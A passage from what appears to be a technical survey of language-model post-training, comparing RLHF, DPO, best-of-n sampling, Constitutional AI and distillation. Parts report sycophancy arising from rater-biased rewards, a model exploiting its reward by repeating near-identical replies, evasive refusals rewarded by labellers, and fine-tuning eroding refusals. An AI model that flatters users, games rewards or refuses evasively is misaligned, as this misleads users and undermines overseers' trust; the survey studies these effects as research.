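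RLHF therefore doesn't have to make models sycophantic, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, draws the same conclusion from the result. But in practice, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that such gaps shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. A starting model that is confident about the facts is less affected, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. They also derived a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To apply it, a trainer must recognise when the model is agreeing with a false claim, which is the original difficulty with hard questions.

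Raters' preferences can also have milder effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility. Lambert describes more familiar habits in models after RLHF, which he calls "chattiness": longer replies, bulleted lists, heavy formatting and emojis.

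### What the student can't separate

Now suppose that a developer trains a student on the replies of a teacher that has been through all this. The reward that shaped the teacher can be written as $r=q+b$, where $q$ is real quality and $b$ is whatever else raters or the reward model happened to favour. The formula for the best policy then becomes

$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{b(x,y)/\beta}$$

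SFT trains the student to match the left-hand side. The training data contains the teacher's replies but not their scores or the replies that lost, so nothing in it separates features that made a reply good from features that merely pleased raters. In the example above, 84% of the demonstrations that respond to a false claim would agree with it. A student that copied them accurately would agree just as often, whatever its rate before training. This follows from the loss, but the student may pick up less of the habit if few training prompts contain false claims.

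The student also learns the teacher's strengths from its replies. Those replies can be better than any the teacher's raters could have written, so they give the student demonstrations that no human demonstrator could have supplied. People can recognize better replies than they can write, which is a reason to use human comparisons somewhere in a model's ancestry, but not to repeat them for every model.

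A developer can try to keep the teacher's merits and remove its flaws by filtering its replies, which works for flaws the filter can detect. If the filter is another reward model trained on similar comparisons, it will probably share the teacher's biases and keep the flattering replies.

Copying alone at least does not raise the bias above the teacher's level, because the student is not trained to maximize a reward. The bias can grow again if the developer then trains the student with RLHF. The student is now the reference policy, so training applies the bias a second time to a model that already has it. With the same raters and $\beta=0.2$, agreement with false claims would rise from 84% to 98%.

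## Whether the reinforcement step, or the human, can be replaced

The Reddit and InstructGPT experiments both trained a reward model on human comparisons, then used it to train the language model with PPO. A developer could therefore replace at least two parts of RLHF separately: the reinforcement step and the people who judge the replies.

### Using comparisons without PPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the formula for the best policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

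$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Apart from the last term, a reply's reward depends on how much more likely the reply is under the best policy than under the reference policy. In the example with three replies and $\beta=1$, the probability of the correct reply A rose from 0.2 to 0.754, and that of the false reply B fell from 0.3 to 0.153. The logarithms of the ratios 0.754/0.2 and 0.153/0.3 differ by 2, which is the difference between the rewards of A and B.

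Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. Let $m_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of reply $y$. The reward model's loss then becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{m_\theta(y_w)}{m_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

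In DPO, the language model takes the place of the reward model, and training runs over a fixed set of comparisons, much as SFT runs over a fixed set of demonstrations. Each step raises the winning reply's probability and lowers the losing reply's, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate into poor text. With it, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did and matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. One weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so training can also reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the losing reply's probability falls further.

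Best-of-$n$ sampling followed by ordinary SFT on the winning replies also avoids PPO. Meta used this method, which it called rejection sampling, for several rounds of Llama 2's training. In the three-reply example, four samples include the correct reply with probability $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would therefore give that reply 59% of the time after one round and 97% after a second. The loss is the same as for copying demonstrations, and human preferences affect only which replies the model copies.

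Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, turned this into a continuous loop to test whether RLHF owes its success to the reward model or to PPO. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote a batch of replies, typically 16, and a reward model kept the best. The model then took one training step on the loss

$$\mathcal L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,p_\theta)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

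where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the winners and $p_0$ is the original model. The first term is the SFT loss on the winners, and the second penalises departures from the original model. Without that penalty, the model earned the highest rewards by writing nearly the same thing in reply to different prompts.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF scored higher than PPO under a second reward model trained on different prompts. It was also easier to run. When the researchers varied the training settings, 85% of SuperHF runs raised the reward, compared with 15% of PPO runs. They had spent months tuning PPO, so its poor results may partly reflect how hard it is to tune. SuperHF took about six times as long to train.

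The quality judgements were less clear. GPT-4 gave SuperHF the highest overall rating of eight models. But in direct comparisons, it ranked SuperHF below a model fine-tuned, without a reward model, on the replies people had preferred in paired comparisons. GPT-4's rankings were also circular, since it placed that model below Alpaca and Alpaca below SuperHF.

Whether SuperHF still counts as reinforcement depends partly on the definition. The model writes replies, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well, which would fit Goldberg's broad use of "RL". The experiment is evidence that a developer can do without PPO, but it doesn't test whether training the model on its own replies is necessary.

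### Why the longer route works better

If DPO and RLHF aim at the same optimum using the same comparisons, they ought to produce equally good models. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions they do. The main condition is that reward models and policies are equally expressive, so that each reward function one can learn corresponds to a policy one can learn. Suppose that $\hat\pi$ is the policy that fits the comparisons best under DPO's loss. The best-fitting reward is then $\hat r=\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and putting it into the formula for the best policy gives

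$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

So reinforcement learning reaches the same policy as DPO, but less directly. Information theory makes any advantage of reinforcement learning even more puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling more replies from the policy adds no human judgements.

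In practice, training a reward model and optimizing the policy against it usually works better than training the policy directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open models. They used DPO in both arms so that a difference between algorithms could not explain the result. The offline arm trained directly on the existing comparisons. For the online arm, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online arm's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about that size when they used smaller fractions of the data. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human data.

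They then tested five explanations for the gap and found evidence against each, though they could not rule any of them out completely:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh replies from the current model are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they add no human judgement |
| Offline training fails to keep the model near its starting point | Both arms used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
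| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both arms used the same algorithm, and nearly tripling the online data barely helped |
| Reward models can learn from more varied data | An online round still helped when all the compared summaries came from a single model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar replies | They were already more accurate on familiar replies, which this explanation doesn't account for |

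They favour the explanation that checking is simpler to learn than generating. In their maze example, a reward model has to learn only that a good path reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. Similarly, a language model's probability for each token has to account for everything that might follow, whereas a reward model scores the finished text. With a limited number of comparisons, training may find a good simple rule for judging more reliably than it finds a good policy. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies.

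This explanation fits another of their results, that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size. It also predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is no simpler than generating. When the task was to write two-word summaries, the online round improved the win rate by at most about one point. They also tried replacing the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that matches a summary's words against a reference summary. To predict that score, a reward model would in effect have to know the reference, and a model that knew the reference could simply write it out. The online round gave no improvement in this test.

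The two correct predictions are stronger support for the hypothesis than the failure of its rivals, since there could always be a sixth explanation. But all of this evidence comes from summarisation, judged by GPT-4o or an automatic metric instead of people. If Swamy and colleagues are right, reinforcement makes better use of scarce comparisons, and its advantage should disappear when there are enough of them.

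Reinforcement can also help when there are no comparisons at all. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, first trained a model with SFT and then ran PPO with the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

A reply scores well if SFT made it more likely. If the SFT model is also the reference policy, the optimal policy is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,(p_{\mathrm{SFT}}/p_{\mathrm{base}})^{1/\beta}$, so the second stage moves the model further in the direction SFT already moved it.

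For Mistral 7B, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4. On AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of chat replies, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%. On an instruction-following test, Llama 3 8B scored 41% with this reward, 31% after PPO with a reward model trained on preferences, and 28% after SFT alone. Some of the benefit credited to comparisons may therefore come from practice, though these benchmarks measure skill and helpfulness, not safety.

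### Whether copying generalises

Practising on its own replies might also help a model behave well on prompts unlike those in its training data. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-$n$ sampling on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs, but its replies were less varied. One would expect this loss of variety from the formula for the best policy, which shifts probability towards a few high-scoring replies.

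The slogan that came to dominate the debate is the title of a later paper. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards arithmetically to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt stated the new rule each time. These were the success rates under the new rules, measured per step for navigation:

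| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 81% to 1% probably happened because the model kept answering "northeast" when the prompt now asked for "left", not because it forgot how to navigate. If every demonstration follows the same rule, a model can fit all of them without learning to read the rule in the prompt. The RL model could also revise its answer several times using a checker's feedback, and Chu and colleagues found that allowing more attempts improved generalisation. They still needed some SFT first, because without it the model's output format was too unstable for RL to work.

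Critics have since argued that the result depends on what the SFT data contains. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations lacked long chains of reasoning, and that many other comparisons measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it learned something that generalised. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that plain SFT could match or beat RL when the data was suitable. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result with worked reasoning and varied prompts. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

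The most direct reply came in November 2026, when Hou, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that RL usually gets far more training data than SFT, because the model writes many attempts at each problem. When they gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, it generalised much better. It generalised as well as RL when they matched the total number of attempts, and better than RL when they used a careful mixture of data sources. That mixture also did much better than solutions from a larger model alone, which is a reason for caution about copying a single strong teacher.

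The loss itself may also be part of the problem. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats SFT as reinforcement learning with a badly chosen reward. The connection is an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the usual update in reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for anything else. A demonstration that the model already produces 80% of the time gets a reward of 1.25, and one that it produces 1% of the time gets a reward of 100. Training therefore pulls the model hardest towards the demonstrations it is least likely to produce. Schulman thought SFT taught models to make things up in the same way. The proposed fix is to give less weight to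 targets that are improbable under the model.

Even if these replies are right, RL leaves a model closer to where it started and makes it forget less than supervised fine-tuning does, according to studies that *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reviews. That matters for safety because further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Taken together, the replies refute the slogan as a general law. SFT generalises poorly from small, uniform datasets, and can do much better with more varied ones. But apart from the work of Kirk and colleagues, almost all of this evidence comes from card games, navigation and reasoning problems that a program can check. An equivalent test of alignment would train a model to refuse some kinds of harmful request, or to be honest about some subjects, and then test it on others. Even Kirk and colleagues measured the quality of ordinary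 replies, not refusals or honesty. (Preference training also seems to change a model's stances on contested questions only slightly.)

### Replacing the human judge

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the reinforcement step but removed people from part of the judging. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful replies. They started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. When a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it suggested an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its reply according to one of 16 written principles and rewrite it. The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt, they used SFT to train a pretrained model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

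The second stage replaced the human judge with a separate language model. The SFT model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and the judge model chose between them according to a principle, such as which one a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give. Its probabilities for the two replies became the label, so less certain judgements counted for less. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

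Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the SFT stage alone, the model was less harmful than the original assistant, but more harmful than the model trained on human labels and less helpful than either. Copying good rewrites thus reduced harmfulness, and the reinforcement stage reduced it further.

The comparison with human labels was not quite fair. Workers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive replies, such as saying only that the assistant can't answer. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies that explained the objection, so the human-labelled model lost points for evasiveness that its training had encouraged. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI judge is better than people who follow the same instructions. It does show how easily a developer can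 change an AI judge's standard, since rewriting a few principles takes much less work than collecting new labels. The AI judge also had faults. With too much training, the model began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

People still wrote the principles, the sample judgements and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. The assistant that wrote the first replies had also been trained on human comparisons. But in the main version, a pretrained model with no preference training judged harm. It could tell which reply was less harmful from a principle, a few examples and what it had learned in pretraining. This is some evidence against the ancestral version of the claim, at least for the judging.

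### When the judge is better than the teacher

Unlike a person, a language model that can judge replies can also write them cheaply. A developer with access to GPT-4 could use it to compare a student model's replies, or simply train the student on GPT-4's own. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared these two uses.

Many open models at the time had been through SFT on replies from GPT-3.5, followed by preference training with GPT-4 as the judge. The second stage improved them a lot, and developers took this as evidence for preference training. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from switching to a stronger model. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, in different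 ways:

| SFT on replies by | Preference training judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Often more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as the row above, or better, for every base model |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than SFT on GPT-4's replies alone |

The scores are win rates against text-davinci-003 on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The researchers found the same pattern when they used Claude in place of GPT-4. They concluded that the benefit of the preference stage was "virtually entirely due" to using a weaker model for the demonstrations than for the feedback.

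The design gave preference training several advantages. The judge that supplied the feedback also graded the final test, using the same instructions. The pipelines with feedback used 10% of the prompts for SFT and 90% for comparisons, and that 10% was enough to get most of the benefit of SFT. Each comparison included one of the teacher's replies, which worked better than comparing two of the student's own. Copying GPT-4 still did at least as well. However, GPT-4 might rate text higher when it resembles its own, which would help a student that copies it.

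To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions ranked from worst to best. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but it had to work with what the student already did, and the student almost never tried the best actions. SFT on the teacher's choices took it straight to the teacher's level. The formula for the best policy has the same limit. The simulation also suggests when preference training should win, which is when the student sometimes produces replies better than the teacher's. (On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades each token of the student's own attempts, combines the two approaches.)

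The choice of base model mattered too. When each model had preference training on its own replies, Mistral 7B scored 71% and Llama 7B scored 45%. When each was trained on the other's replies instead, Mistral scored 69% and Llama 48%, so the quality of the sampled replies explained little of the difference between the models.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback, because paid annotators may prefer long, well-informed answers that they would not write themselves. The experiments tested how well models follow instructions, so preference training might still be useful for teaching safe behaviour.

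### Which ingredient survives

Each of these methods removes part of RLHF and keeps some other source of information about which replies are good:

| Method | What it removes | What still tells good replies from bad | Does the model train on its own new replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing comparisons | Separate reward model and reinforcement | Human comparisons | No |
| Best-of-$n$ with SFT, or SuperHF | PPO | A reward model fitted to human comparisons | Yes |
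| Self-Rewarding PPO | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | Human labels for harm | Written principles for harm, human comparisons for helpfulness | Yes |
| SFT on GPT-4's replies | The student's own preference training | The training that produced GPT-4 | No |

PPO, a separate reward model, human comparisons and practice on the model's own replies are each missing from at least one method in the table that worked, though usually on narrow tests. For ordinary conduct, these results refute the strict claim that RLHF is necessary. They also refute the claim that any one of these four parts is necessary.

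The last row doesn't rule out the ancestral version of the claim, that preference training is needed somewhere in a model's history. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so Sharma and colleagues' student models may have managed without preference training partly because their teacher had already had it. To test this, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a teacher that writes equally good replies but has no preference training anywhere in its history.

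## What a student learns from a teacher's outputs

Students trained only on GPT-4's replies did as well as students that also had preference training. A plain copying loss can pass on behaviour that took RLHF to create. Developers use "distillation" for three different procedures, and how much behaviour is passed on depends on what the loss measures and how the student copies.

### Three ways to copy

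The simplest procedure is to generate replies to a set of prompts with the teacher, then train the student on them with SFT. Kim and Rush introduced this in 2016 as sequence-level distillation. It needs only the teacher's text, so it works even with a chat service that doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

A teacher can also supply its probability $q(a)$ for every token $a$ in the vocabulary $V$. At each position, the student then minimises

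$$-\sum_{a\in V}q(a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

In the sentence about the blue whale, a sampled reply contains only the word "huge". The full probabilities might be 0.5 for "huge", 0.4 for "enormous" and almost nothing for "tiny", so the student learns from one position what it would need many replies to learn through SFT. The developer must have access to these probabilities, and Lambert notes that the teacher and student often need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

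On-policy distillation changes who writes the text. The student replies to a prompt, the teacher computes its own probabilities at each position of that reply, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation would be like having a coach who grades each of the novice's moves.

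### Why text alone can be enough

For a single prompt, the average SFT loss on the teacher's replies splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_T}\big[-\log\pi_S(y\mid x)\big]=H\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the teacher's replies are and does not depend on the student, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the KL divergence from teacher to student. This divergence reaches zero when the student gives every reply the same probability as the teacher does. The student will match the teacher on the chosen prompts if there are enough samples and the student's network can represent the teacher's behaviour.

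In the three-reply example, RLHF left the teacher with probabilities of 0.75 for the correct reply A, 0.15 for the false reply B and 0.09 for C, which ignores the question. Suppose the student starts where the teacher was before RLHF, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its average loss on the teacher's replies is 1.46. The teacher's entropy accounts for 0.72 of this, and the other 0.74 is the KL divergence, which training can remove. As the divergence shrinks, the student approaches the teacher's probabilities. The student needs no reward model, because the rewards have already changed how often the teacher gives each reply.

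The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, even if a different student would give better replies. A student that gave the correct reply 98% of the time and each of the others 1% would be better than its teacher, but its loss would be 1.15, higher than that of a student that matched the teacher exactly. Real datasets tend to have one reply per prompt, so the student has to learn the teacher's frequencies from many similar prompts. Even 100 replies to the same prompt would be enough to estimate the share of false ones only to within about four percentage points.

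### Filtering the replies

A developer can get a student that is better than its teacher by discarding bad replies before training. If a filter keeps reply $y$ with probability $k(y)$, the student approaches

$$\pi_S(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_T(y\mid x)\,k(y)$$

If the filter removes every false reply in the example, the student's probabilities approach 0.89 for A and 0.11 for C, and the average reward rises from 1.41 to 1.67. If the filter let through one false reply in ten, the probabilities would be 0.87 for A, 0.02 for the false reply and 0.11 for C. In both cases C becomes slightly more common, because the filter checks only for falsehood, and C ignores the question without saying anything false.

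Since $k(y)=e^{\log k(y)}$, filtering has the same form as the formula for RLHF's best policy, with $\log k(y)$ in place of $r/\beta$. So a filter is a simple kind of reward, and it can be based on human preferences, an answer key or another model's scores. But it can only select from the teacher's answers, so if the teacher never answers a prompt well, a strict filter leaves no demonstration for that prompt. Lambert considers choosing prompts and filtering replies crucial to good results.

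### Missing prompts and rare replies

The KL identity applies only to prompts in the dataset. If the dataset contains no harmful requests, a student that refuses all such requests can have exactly the same loss as one that refuses none. The student's starting parameters and how training generalises determine which one the developer gets.

Even on the chosen prompts, a sample of the teacher's replies can miss rare ones. If the teacher does something once in 1,000 replies on average, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. When developers train each new model on the previous one's outputs, rare facts and styles can fade, which researchers call model collapse. Lambert thinks human data, several teachers and good filters largely prevent this.

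The student can also give replies that the teacher almost never gives. Suppose it matches the teacher except that 1% of its replies are of a dangerous kind that the teacher writes once in a million replies. The KL divergence from teacher to student is only 0.01, so the loss in the example would rise from 0.72 to 0.73, which a developer could easily miss. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, from student to teacher, which is 0.08. It is larger because it averages over the student's replies, where the dangerous ones are much more common.

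The direction of the divergence matters most when the student is too small to match its teacher. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) explain in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that the usual forward divergence trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write. A small student may do this by giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, and so hallucinate. The reverse divergence lets the student concentrate on some of the teacher's likely replies, but makes its outputs less varied. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that the reverse divergence also gives an unstable training signal where the teacher's predictions are uncertain.

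Many implementations save computation by scoring only the token that the student chose:

$$\log\frac{q(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

A negative score trains the student to use a token less, but doesn't show it what to write instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a better token gets little direct reinforcement if the student almost never considers it. RLHF has the same problem with replies that never appear in the samples. When DeepSeek merged its specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields into one, it used on-policy distillation with the teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used the whole vocabulary because estimates from single tokens can be noisy and make training unstable.

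An imperfect copy may still be a good starting point for more training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a model assigns to high-quality replies, and argues that best-of-$n$ sampling and later post-training can succeed only if coverage is high enough. Next-token training improves coverage, although this is not its objective, and coverage generalises faster than the loss. So a student whose loss is still well above the minimum may already give good replies often enough for a later stage to select them.

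### How early mistakes grow

During SFT, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It matters most in long replies and dialogues, where one odd step can lead to a situation that the teacher never showed. For example, if the teacher always declines to help plan a burglary, its transcripts contain no conversation in which the assistant has already given half the plan, so a student that starts to comply has seen no demonstration of stopping.

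Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert at a share $\epsilon$ of the steps when it follows the expert's path, and each step costs at most 1. If $J$ is the total expected cost over $T$ steps, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake at any of the $T$ steps can spoil every step after it. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, an average of 0.1 steps would go wrong if each mistake affected only its own step. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the average is about 5, and the upper bound is 10.

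Their remedy, DAgger, has the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains the learner again. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most $u$ of added loss, the learner's extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own path. On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models.

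Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with T5, a family of Google models, using a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. It improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The students all went through SFT first, because a teacher can give useful feedback only on text of adequate quality. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading feedback after a student's error, which makes sense because the teacher is then continuing text it would probably never have written.

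### Whether length is really the problem

Lambert treats the $T^2$ bound as only an analogy for language models, because they predict probabilities instead of choosing single actions that are right or wrong. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that SFT can do much better than the bound suggests. They assume that the student could represent the expert exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that quality is a single grade between 0 and $R$ for the whole sequence. Let $J$ now stand for the expected grade, $n$ for the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies the student could learn. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

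$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Sequence length doesn't appear in Foster and colleagues' bound. The proof uses the probability that student and expert disagree anywhere in a sequence, which is the same whichever of them writes it. Moving from the expert's text to the student's therefore adds no error. The older bound is also correct, but it takes the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues work out how much whole sequences can differ after training with the SFT loss.

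Language-model teachers sample their replies at random, so this exact formula doesn't cover them. For random experts, the shortfall in general shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The shortfall still doesn't depend on length. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no on-policy method improves on these guarantees across all cases.

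The experiments mostly supported this. Longer episodes did not make imitation worse for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. Imitation did get worse with length when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex network.

In distillation, the assumption most likely to fail is that the student can represent the teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) shows that without this assumption, next-token training can produce a student whose error grows with output length, even when a much better student of the same size exists. The paper's example is distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. In the worst case, no loss that adds up errors token by token avoids this problem, including the losses used in on-policy methods. The case for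 on-policy distillation therefore rests mainly on experiments.

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Song and Zheng describe a 2025 study of distillation during pretraining that held the student's size and the amount of data fixed. Improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, then hurt it. Drift should be a minor worry when a model copies another of its own size and family, but a larger one when a small model copies a frontier model's long replies.

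### RLHF as a cure for drift

Exposure bias suggests another explanation for RLHF's advantage over SFT. RLHF scores the model's own replies, so it might repair drift even if the human comparisons added nothing to the demonstrations. This explanation draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best possible, then trains the learner to earn that reward. Because the learner acts for itself during training, the reward can correct it in situations that no demonstration covered. The gains from Self-Rewarding PPO, which took its reward from demonstrations alone, are consistent with this explanation.

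In theory, though, learning a reward from the demonstrations and then training on it shouldn't help. With a KL penalty, the reward that best explains the demonstrations gives the same policy as SFT, just as RLHF in theory gives the same policy as DPO. Any benefit has to come from the ways real training differs from the theory. As the model drifts, it may also produce replies that the reward model can't score reliably.

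If RLHF mostly repairs drift, a student with access to a good teacher needs it less. Like RLHF, on-policy distillation corrects the student's own text, but it does so at every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole reply. RLHF can still take a model beyond its demonstrations, which neither inverse reinforcement learning nor unfiltered distillation is designed to do.

### A teacher that is only a base model with a prompt

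None of the mathematics requires the teacher to have had RLHF. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a base model as the teacher and gave it a long prompt. Two of the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They then trained a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were there. With $p_0$ as the original model, $C$ as the prompt and $X$ as text drawn from a large corpus, the loss is

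$$\mathcal L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

This is context distillation, which differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. The paper illustrates the difference with a toy example. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not immediately predict 64, because it has learned that such lists occur but does not have one in its context.

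In models of up to 52 billion parameters, context distillation reduced the toxicity of generated text about as much as the prompt did. Larger models improved more on toxic inputs. The prompt also improved the models' results on a set of comparisons about harm, although none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. In conversation, contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled model, choosing it about 53% of the time.

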